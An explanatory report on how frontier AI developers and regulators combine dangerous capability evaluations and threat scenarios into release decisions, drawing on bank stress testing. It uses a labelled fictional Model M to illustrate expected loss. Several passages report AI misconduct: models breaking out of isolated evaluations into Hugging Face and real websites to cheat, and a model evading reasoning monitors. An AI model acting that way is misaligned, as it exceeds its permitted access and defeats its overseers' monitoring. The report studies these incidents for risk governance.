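# Combining dangerous capability evaluations into one decision to release an AI model

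## The decision to release a model and the terms it needs

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time. Before releasing one, the developer tests whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and whether it might act on its own against its operators' wishes. Researchers call these tests dangerous capability evaluations. They produce dozens of results in very different forms, from exam scores to virologists' opinions, and the developer has to combine them into one decision about whether to release the model and to whom.

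The practice is recent. OpenAI first published a policy for such decisions in December 2023, well before any model came near the abilities that worried the company. Less than three years later, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the level of cyberattack skill that the policy labels Critical, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

### The evidence before a release

The quickest evidence comes from automated tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document published with the model, includes several on known biological weapons. In two long virology tasks, the model had to plan the acquisition of a dangerous virus from start to finish. It scored 0.81 and 0.87; Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. In another test, the model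 had to design DNA fragments that would get past screening at gene-synthesis companies and still assemble into a virus. It met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens, but Anthropic doubts that the grading reflects what would work in a laboratory and plans to retire the test.

A perfect score can be as hard to interpret as a middling one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 newer flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

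Scores describe only the model, while an uplift study measures how much the model helps people, by giving one group access to it and withholding it from another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of novices who act out a core sequence of steps in a biological attack, with and without a model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites two studies whose results may seem to conflict. In one, nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work. The difference may arise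 simply because writing instructions is easier than carrying them out. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so its result is weak evidence about a model released at the end of 2026.

Developers also test their safeguards. OpenAI tested Astra on a set of jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's training to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of those that sought help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker's actual chance of success could be lower than the remaining 8.5%, because OpenAI also runs classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for misuse, and its staff investigate suspicious accounts. It could also be higher, because a real attacker can try more than once and use methods that are not in the test set.

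The decision also draws on expert judgment, and experts disagree. Anthropic had specialists work with Mythos 5.1 on attack scenarios and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few people in the world could offer). Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable colleague, but a third gave it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2.

Outside evaluators add another opinion, though they usually see less of the model than its developer does. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November and was "uncertain" but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR used ordinary programming access and some information that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit the summary before METR approved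 the final text.

### The choices open to the developer

The developer can release the model, release it in restricted form, or withhold it. Restricted release has become the usual choice for the most capable models. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections, then released the model broadly but at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Anthropic releases a single model under two names. Claude Fable is open to everyone and blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos has looser blocks and is available only to organizations and individuals that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company kept this arrangement in November.

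A decision to hold a model back need not be final. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), in established risk management an organization that finds a risk too high adds protections and reassesses the risk, repeating this until the risk is acceptable or the organization gives up. It can also recall a product already on the market. Holding a model back does not remove all of the risk, because developers use their newest models internally before releasing them to anyone else. OpenAI points out that a model with advanced cyber skills could do damage from inside the company without a malicious user.

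### The basic terms

A *threat scenario* is a description of a chain of events by which a model contributes to a particular serious harm. In a simple example from Ziosi and colleagues, a criminal group with moderate resources uses AI to collect the email addresses of small businesses, write malware and compose convincing phishing messages, and then holds the victims' data for ransom. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something the scenario depends on, such as writing the malware, but does not test the rest of the chain. CSIS notes, for example, that a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying the centrifuges needed to carry it out.

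A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. A model passes Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The threshold concerns what the model can do, not how much harm will follow. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 abilities but released it because it judged the safeguards sufficient.

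A *safeguard* is any measure that makes harm through the model less likely or less severe. Anthropic's safeguards for CB-1 include classifiers that check conversations as they happen, controls on who may bypass those classifiers, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Anthropic put the residual risk of a catastrophe under CB-1 at "low, but still not negligible". People sometimes confuse residual risk with *marginal risk*, which is the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already make possible. A model that writes phishing emails no better than free software does poses little marginal risk of phishing, even if phishing is common.

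The remaining terms are numerical. The *probability* of a scenario is the chance that it happens within a stated period, for instance 2% over one year of deployment. The period matters because a 2% chance each year comes to nearly 10% over five years. The *loss* is the size of the harm if the scenario happens, measured in the same unit for every scenario. If an attack on a power grid would cause 50 billion dollars' worth of damage, disruption and deaths, its loss is 50 billion dollars. Putting deaths into dollars is a choice that people can reasonably object to, but losses can't be added together without a common unit.

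A *risk measure* is a rule that turns a range of possible losses and their probabilities into one number. The simplest is the *expected loss*, the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. A 10% chance of losing 40 billion dollars and a 90% chance of losing nothing give an expected loss of 4 billion dollars. Other risk measures, such as value-at-risk and expected shortfall, describe the high end of the range of losses. With any of these measures, a developer also needs a *risk limit*, the level above which it refuses or restricts release. It might refuse to release any model with an expected loss above 5 billion dollars.

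### From many results to one decision

Someone has to translate the evidence above into a probability and a loss for each scenario, because none of it gives these directly. A score of 0.81 on a virology task, for example, does not mean an 81% chance of an attack. Someone then has to combine the scenarios. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed practice at each stage of risk management and found that developers' policies mostly judge one risk at a time, and that any method for combining risks is "often absent or left implicit".

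Combining the evaluations is difficult partly because the harms differ in kind. Ransomware costs money, a pathogen kills people, and propaganda erodes trust, a loss that is hard to price. Ziosi and colleagues list such harms together and say they may seem incommensurable, meaning that no common scale fits them all.

The harms also differ in how well they can be measured. Tests of cyberattack skill can come fairly close to real attacks because both take place on computers. A biological attack needs materials and laboratory work that a safe test can only imitate. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators and they cannot stop it, has very little precedent. Some of the evidence is therefore close to observation, while some is mostly argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case that misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) poses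 little danger on eight numbered claims, one of which is that the company's analysis of the threats is sufficient.

Scenarios depend on one another, too. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information that would help them cheat. A developer that tested hacking skill and obedience separately could have found each result acceptable and still missed what the two could lead to together. Astra's results raise a similar but milder problem. OpenAI found Astra better than its predecessor at resisting jailbreaks and staying within its permitted tasks, but harder to monitor. Astra had more control over its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble, and could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to. No single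 test can determine how much good behavior makes up for a given loss of visibility.

For now, people settle such questions by judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his commentary on Anthropic's safety document for those models, called the company's threshold decisions "a function of vibes". He added that the decisions are mostly good, and he agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of its higher biological threshold. But he wanted to know which score would have changed the company's mind. That is a fair request, because if nobody can name that score in advance, an outsider cannot tell whether the company based its decision on the result or had already decided.

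### Model M

A fictional case lets us compare rules for combining risks on the same figures. A developer wants to release Model M for one year. The developer has put safeguards in place and settled on four threat scenarios, each with a residual probability and a loss. The numbers are invented and are not estimates of the danger from any real model.

| Threat scenario | Residual probability over one year | Loss (billions of dollars) | Probability × loss (billions of dollars) |
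|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale fraud | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Infrastructure cyberattack | 2% | 50 | 1.0 |
| Biological attack | 0.3% | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| Loss of control | 0.1% | 2,000 | 2.0 |
| Expected loss | | | 6.2 |

Each scenario either happens once in the year or does not happen, and its loss is fixed. The four scenarios are also independent, so whether one happens does not affect the chance of the others. This independence assumption is convenient, but doubtful after the Hugging Face break-in.

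To get the expected loss, multiply each probability by its loss and add the results:

0.20 × 1 + 0.02 × 50 + 0.003 × 1,000 + 0.001 × 2,000 = 6.2

Expected losses always add, so the sum would be the same if the scenarios were not independent. The expected loss of 6.2 billion dollars therefore doesn't show whether the disasters tend to happen together. The figure is an average over many imagined years, most with no loss and a few with very large losses, and is not a forecast. In about 78 years out of 100, none of the four disasters would happen, and no combination of them costs 6.2 billion.

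Fraud is by far the most likely scenario but contributes only about 3% of the total expected loss. The biological attack and loss of control together contribute about 81%, although the chance that either happens in the year is only 0.4%. These two scenarios also have the weakest evidence. If the true probability of a biological attack were 0.6% instead of 0.3%, the expected loss would rise to 9.2 billion dollars, and the tests described above could not distinguish between those two probabilities. Doubling the probability of fraud would add only 0.2 billion dollars.

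The next sections describe how developers make these decisions today, how to choose scenarios, and where the probabilities and losses for each scenario could come from. Later sections apply the competing rules to Model M, starting with separate limits for each scenario and moving on to combined measures, disputed probabilities and shared causes. The report then covers where to set the limit, what form of release to choose and how to check the decision afterwards.

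## How AI developers combine their evaluation results today

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, but none of these policies contains a calculation like the one for Model M. All three companies first judge each kind of danger against its own capability threshold. Anthropic then writes a short judgment on overall risk. OpenAI used to take the highest score in any category as the overall score, but now relies on a committee's judgment. Google DeepMind requires a separate argument for each threshold that a model has reached.

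### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, has four capability thresholds.

Two of these thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. CB-1, described above, covers weapons that already exist. A model crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could do the work of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic has in mind a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs, but would otherwise have to recruit such a specialist.

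Another threshold concerns misaligned models in positions of trust. It applies when an organization relies heavily on a model with access to sensitive assets, and the model could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. For now, this is most likely inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with its successors' training or the evidence about their safety.

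The remaining threshold is for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if AI seemed to have doubled the pace of AI progress and the trend suggested still faster acceleration. In July, the company clarified that steady progress does not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI.

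Cyberattacks are not on this list. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August risk assessment, Mowshowitz finds the omission odd. He understands the argument that a cyberattack alone is not catastrophic enough, but thinks a developer has to deal with the danger in practice. Anthropic does test its models' hacking skills and restrict their use, so a danger can affect the terms of a release without counting toward the company's stated overall risk.

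Crossing a threshold does not automatically stop a release either. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. At CB-1, for example, it plans to maintain its existing protections. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

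Anthropic's current commitment is weaker than its previous one. Until February 2026, the company had committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. But every developer can make this argument, and if they all do, nobody will pause. Anthropic partly addresses this problem with promises that depend on its competitors. For instance, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. However, it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a condition holds.

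### From four judgments to one

Anthropic combines its findings in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. For each threat, the company must analyze the residual risk and discuss whether a model has crossed the threshold. It must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits of its work justify the risks.

The only instruction in Anthropic's policy for the middle step is "We will provide an overall risk assessment." Anthropic does not define a scale for the ratings, explain how to weigh one threat against another, or specify what level of overall risk would be too high.

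The policy is much more specific about who decides. Anthropic's specialists draft the report, and colleagues check it for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and make the final decision about any resulting development or deployment. After deciding, they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

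The one exception is when Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but wants to go ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The rule makes sense, since the argument is tempting for a company with a model to sell. However, it applies only once someone has judged the industry's risk to be high, and the policy doesn't define "high" either.

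A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication, so it isn't a decision about a single model. When Anthropic releases a model between reports, it publishes a system card, and if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, it must analyze that model's risks separately. The overall assessment can therefore come months before or after a release.

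According to the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the CB-1 threshold but not the CB-2 threshold. It judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Claude Mythos 5, and gave it the same protections as Claude Opus 4.8. Comparing a new model with one already assessed saves a great deal of work. But if the company underestimated the danger from the earlier model, it will repeat the mistake with the new one.

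### The February 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy in February 2026. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. It rated the risks of sabotage by a model and of known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk of new chemical or biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

The report is about 100 pages long, but Section 6.3, on overall risk and whether the benefits justify it, is two sentences. The first states that the risk from each threat is low, with a caveat about "acceleration dynamics". The second states that Anthropic's work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do useful things, but the sentence has a stray "while" and no main clause. The executive summary has a correct version, so the error does not hide anything, though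 it suggests that the section got little attention.

The caveat about acceleration dynamics is brief but important. Anthropic uses the term for the ways its work may speed up AI development elsewhere. For example, other companies can train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic acknowledges that these effects are hard to quantify and that they qualify its conclusions about low risk. None of the four ratings covers them, so the overall assessment is the natural place to weigh them, but in Section 6.3 Anthropic only promises to keep assessing them.

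Finding that each risk is low does not settle how large the risks are together. Four low risks might add up to another low risk or to something worse, depending on how low they are and how they affect one another. Anthropic, for example, treats sabotage as a priority because it could make other catastrophes much more likely. In its example, if sabotage raised the likelihood of a catastrophe by 50%, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that from the catastrophe.

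In Model M, sabotage of this sort would raise the probabilities in the table's existing rows rather than add a fifth row. If it raised the probability of a biological attack by half, from 0.3% to 0.45%, the expected loss would grow by $1.5 billion. Automated research could have a similar effect, because faster AI progress could bring all the other dangers sooner. Reading the four ratings side by side does not reveal these connections.

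The ratings are also ambiguous, because a word like "low" can refer to likelihood, severity or the two combined. For Model M, a reader could reasonably call either fraud or a biological attack the lower risk, depending on the meaning used. The problem is less severe for Anthropic's ratings because the threats they cover are all catastrophic, but it would get worse if the company added cyberattacks or fraud.

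The benefits are even harder to weigh. Anthropic lists several, including discounts for nonprofits, safety methods that other developers have adopted, and advice to governments, but does not estimate how much good they do. It explains that the benefits matter little to the argument while the risks are low, and that it may discuss the benefits in more detail if the risks rise.

That defense of a short section is fair only if the ratings are right. In May, METR reviewed the part on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. In August, Anthropic raised a February rating in its analysis of chemical and biological weapons from very low to low. Anthropic could also have done more with its existing method. It sometimes roughly estimates expected damages when choosing which threats to study, but it did not publish a total.

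### Why the misalignment rating rose

The August 2026 Risk Report raised the estimated risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview had called the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. According to Anthropic's summary of the release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the system card for those models then described the risk as low, before the August report appeared.

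Anthropic attributed the higher rating to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Claude models had open internet access in an evaluation that was supposed to be isolated, and they broke into real websites. Mowshowitz notes that the models had this unintended access in 141,006 runs, with three break-ins. Anthropic found the problem only when it reviewed old records after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

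Although the rating is not about hacking, the hacking incidents changed it because Anthropic's case for low risk depends partly on its ability to notice when a model misbehaves. Anthropic had failed to notice the misbehavior in these incidents, so they were evidence about its monitoring as well as its models.

The August report also contains a more formal argument than anything in section 6.3. Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that its safeguards fail to prevent. It then divides misalignment into three kinds:

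- misalignment that the company already knows about;
- unknown, severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior in many situations;
- unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations.

For each kind, the risk is the product of three quantities:

probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The total is the sum of the three products. This resembles the calculation for Model M, with one more factor for safeguards, but Anthropic fills in the formula with words. It considers harm from known misalignment to be low, and unknown misalignment across many situations to be very unlikely. It is less confident about misalignment that appears only in particular situations. Mowshowitz accepts the formula but calls it an "accounting identity", meaning it is true by definition. He does not know how anyone would measure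 its quantities.

Anthropic's verbal formula first led it to rate misalignment risk as "very low". It then raised the rating to "low" because it had become less certain, though it thought the arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz thinks "very low" was never a possible rating. Anthropic separately rates the risk of engineered misalignment, in which someone deliberately gives a model bad aims, as low. The total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so if it includes engineered misalignment, it must be at least low. Anthropic can reply that its formula covers only accidental misalignment, but then the result does not rate all misalignment risk, and a reader could easily think it does.

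Raising a rating after a bad surprise is sensible, but Mowshowitz points out that the steps from very low to low to medium have no strict definitions. He leans toward medium, and nothing in the published scale shows that either he or Anthropic is wrong.

The company's other ratings in August were no more alarming. It rated the risk from automated research as low, with less confidence than before. It called the risk from chemical and biological weapons low but not negligible, even after disclosing a long gap in its biological filters, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). For new biological weapons, it cited probabilities ranging from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. This 400-fold range helps explain why the company prefers words to numbers in its conclusions.

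Anthropic again concluded that the benefits of continuing to develop AI outweigh the harms. Mowshowitz sees good arguments on both sides but notes that the company cannot be objective about this. He also credits it for disclosing embarrassing failures it could have kept private.

The higher misalignment rating had no obvious effect on what the company did. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic did not plan to release an internal system called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but outsiders can't tell whether the overall assessment played any part in that decision. Mowshowitz could only guess that Model 2 might be too dangerous, that Anthropic might not want to help its competitors, or that the model might be specialized for internal tasks.

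### OpenAI: from the highest score to a committee

OpenAI's original framework (OpenAI, 2023) had the simplest rule of any discussed here. It tied development and deployment to levels of risk, and graded each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards.

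In its August 2024 assessment of GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model low in three categories and just over the threshold for medium in the fourth, persuasion. The overall rating was the highest of the four, so GPT-4o was rated medium. A model rated medium in all four categories would have received the same overall rating, a limitation of any rule that uses only the highest rating.

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced this system with the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion, which had determined GPT-4o's overall rating, is no longer a category. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards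 during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, brings the evidence together. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then assesses the residual risk. It advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, and the leadership makes the decision.

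Under the old system, scoring a model in each category took plenty of judgment, but the last step was mechanical, and anyone who knew the scores could check it. Now the last step also requires judgment. OpenAI has no published formula for a model that is comfortably safe in one category and barely acceptable in the other two. The Safety Advisory Group may well consider such a pattern, as a good committee would, but outsiders can't predict what it will recommend.

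The three categories also omit some risks. OpenAI put some other abilities, including the ability to undermine safeguards, on a separate list for further research, without the same thresholds. A model's willingness to break out of a test, which contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, has no category of its own, so it is up to the Safety Advisory Group to take it into account.

OpenAI may soon change the framework again. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a revision was under way and that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks as reasons for stronger safeguards. OpenAI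 was still applying the 2025 framework when it confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached that threshold.

### Google DeepMind: one argument for each threshold

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets them for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and describes a more exploratory approach to misalignment. The company runs tests designed to give early warning that a model is approaching a level.

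If a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's critical capability levels, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk enough to be acceptable. A company governance body reviews the argument before an external release. For advanced AI research abilities, the company also reviews large-scale internal use, since a model that speeds up AI development could be dangerous even if it is never released.

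The framework's explicit test of acceptability applies to one critical capability level at a time, so a model that reaches two levels needs two adequate arguments. The process does not require a further argument that the two remaining risks are acceptable together, although the reviewers can ask for one.

### What the European code requires

All three companies have signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. Every signatory must address four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

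For each systemic risk, a developer must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must then determine whether "each identified systemic risk" and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors such as tests that underestimate a model or safeguards that someone gets around. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer may not go ahead.

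On this point, the Code is stricter than the companies' own policies. Even if a model passes each test separately, the developer must also justify its conclusion about the total risk. If Model M's developer had signed the Code, it would have to assess the four scenarios together, even after finding each one acceptable. But the Code does not specify how to combine them. The developer could add up expected losses, take the worst tier, or write a two-sentence judgment, as long as it explains why its method is adequate.

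The compulsory list of dangers also differs from the companies' own lists. For example, Anthropic's four thresholds don't include cyberattacks or manipulation. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 for a similar purpose. So a company can reach two conclusions about the same model's overall risk, each based on a different set of dangers.

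### Absent or implicit?

The companies' documents mostly support the judgment of Ziosi and colleagues that methods for combining risks are often absent or implicit, though "implicit" is more accurate. Anthropic has required an overall assessment since February and has published two, but it leaves the method to whoever writes them. OpenAI has a group that could weigh everything together, but no public rule for how it should do so. Google DeepMind comes closest to having no step for combining risks. The clear exception is OpenAI's highest-score rule of 2023, which the company has since abandoned.

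*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still have reached only 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate. Without a limit to compare the total with, even a perfect method of adding risks would not produce a decision. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, but version 3.4 of that policy has no numerical limit on overall risk either.

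The companies have a serious reason for avoiding fixed rules. When Anthropic dropped its requirement for predefined tests in 2024, it argued that such tests can miss new dangers or set off alarms well before a model is dangerous, and that the best tests change too often to fix in advance. The perfect score on ExploitBench that OpenAI could not take at face value supports this argument, because a rule that depended on that score would have needed rewriting within months.

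The drawback is that a company can change the rules when they become inconvenient. Anthropic revised the wording of its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and of its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May. It described the changes as clarifications or a closer fit to the real danger, and they may have been. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is plainly dangerous but has not technically crossed the line. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far, but he wants them to honor their thresholds even when doing so seems pointless, because a commitment does little if the company keeps it only when it already agrees with it.

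## Choosing the threat scenarios

Model M's expected loss of 6.2 billion dollars covers only four threat scenarios. Without the biological attack, the figure would have been 3.2 billion, and the model would have looked about half as dangerous. The developer therefore has to decide which scenarios to include before choosing a rule for combining them.

Bank regulators have long dealt with a similar problem. In a stress test, they ask what a bank would lose under a set of severe but plausible conditions, called a scenario, which someone has to choose. These scenarios differ a little from threat scenarios, because a recession affects all of a bank's loans at once, while a threat scenario leads to one particular harm. The closest equivalent for an AI developer might be a month in which its safeguards stop working, which would make several threat scenarios more likely at the same time.

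### How regulators design a bad year

The US Federal Reserve builds its severe scenario around unemployment. Its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that the scenario follows the pattern of American recessions since the Second World War. Staff first set a path for unemployment, then choose paths for output and other measures that fit it. They may add current dangers that past recessions did not include.

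The Fed's policy calls for unemployment to rise by 3 to 5 percentage points, or by more if needed to reach 10%. Reaching 10% takes a bigger rise when unemployment starts low, so the test tends to be harsher in good times, when banks are most tempted to take risks. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30%, and commercial property loses 39% of its value, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The Fed's announcement, reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Federal Reserve Board finalizes hypothetical scenarios for its annual stress test* (2026), states that the scenarios "are not forecasts".

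All 32 banks in the Federal Reserve's 2026 stress test face the same recession, so their results can be compared. But a bank that mostly makes home loans has different weaknesses from one that trades bonds, so the Fed adds further tests for some banks. Those with large trading operations face a sudden market shock. Those with large trading or custody businesses (custody means holding securities for clients) must also estimate their losses if their largest counterparty defaulted (Federal Reserve, 2026). The default test uses the same rule for all these banks, but the scenario varies because each bank has a different largest counterparty.

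The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, also tests all banks against the same scenario. Its 2025 test put 64 banks through a three-year scenario in which trade and geopolitical conflict cut the EU's output by a cumulative 6.3%. The European Systemic Risk Board, a separate EU body, wrote the scenario and gave each country its own path for growth and house prices. The main difference from the American test is who does the calculation. The Fed runs its own models on the banks' data, while European banks use their own models within limits the authority sets, and supervisors then challenge the results. The European method uses banks' knowledge of their own loans but gives them more room to be optimistic.

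An AI developer could borrow from both. A common core of scenarios would let outsiders compare developers, and the four risks that every signatory of the EU's Code of Practice must address are already close to one. Each developer could then add scenarios for its own products and weak points. Every developer could also adapt the counterparty rule by asking what would happen if the safeguard it relies on most failed. That safeguard might be classifiers at one company and customer vetting at another.

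A decision to release an AI model needs more scenarios than a bank stress test. A single recession scenario can test a whole bank because most of its loans respond to the same few economic conditions. An AI model could contribute to harms as different as fraud and a pandemic, which no single chain of events would cover.

### Publishing the scenarios in advance

For years, the Fed settled the details of its stress test scenario before announcing it to banks each February, and it disclosed only part of how its models worked. In December 2024, it announced that it would open both the scenarios and the models to public comment. Trade groups representing large banks sued it the same month, demanding more transparency and a say in the rules.

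The Fed published its proposals in October 2025, along with draft scenarios, which it had never before put out for comment. Six trade groups praised the change but complained that the Fed kept too much discretion, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. The comments did little to soften the test. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Final Supervisory Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) generally kept the story and its severity, updated the starting values, and reduced the shocks to some mortgage securities and commodities. But this is only one year's experience, and the banks had little immediate reason to press for a milder test, since the Fed had also decided to leave their capital requirements unchanged until 2027.

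The Fed made the new arrangement permanent on September 30, 2026, when its board voted 6–1 to seek comment every year on its scenarios and on significant changes to its models (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Banks with large trading books will also face two market shocks each year instead of one, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss, according to a Chinese news report on the vote (鲍 (Bao), *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). From 2028, the Fed will average each bank's results over two years. Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the changes, warned that they would weaken the test and leave banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, argued that the Fed should stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses.

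Openness about the test can help outsiders find mistakes and banks plan better. The Fed argues that better planning could help banks lend more. But a bank that knows the test can buy assets that do well in it and badly in a real crisis. Revising the scenario each year limits this, because the bank cannot prepare for the same recession indefinitely. However, officials may change the stress-test models less often if every significant change has to go through public comment.

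### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy or guarantee home loans. By mid-2008, they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgages. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), spent almost a decade developing a stress test for them and began applying it in 2002. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) explains how the test worked and why it failed.

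Each company had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad conditions, plus 30% more to cover management and operational problems. The law specified two paths for interest rates, one sharply up and one sharply down. For mortgage losses, it required OFHEO to find the worst on record in a group of neighboring states with at least 5% of the country's population. OFHEO chose loans made in 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma. It then assumed that house prices nationwide would move as they had in that part of the South from 1984 to 1993.

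This was a careful way to choose a severe but plausible scenario, because it had already happened somewhere. Prominent economists concluded that if the companies could meet the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero". Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008, the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

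Frame and colleagues identify the scenario as one of two main problems with OFHEO's test. House prices fell by 11% from peak to trough in the test, but by 18% in the actual crash. In the test, they also rose for the first ten quarters, when new mortgages become more likely to default. The Fed's 2026 scenario has house prices falling by 30%, nearly three times as much as in OFHEO's.

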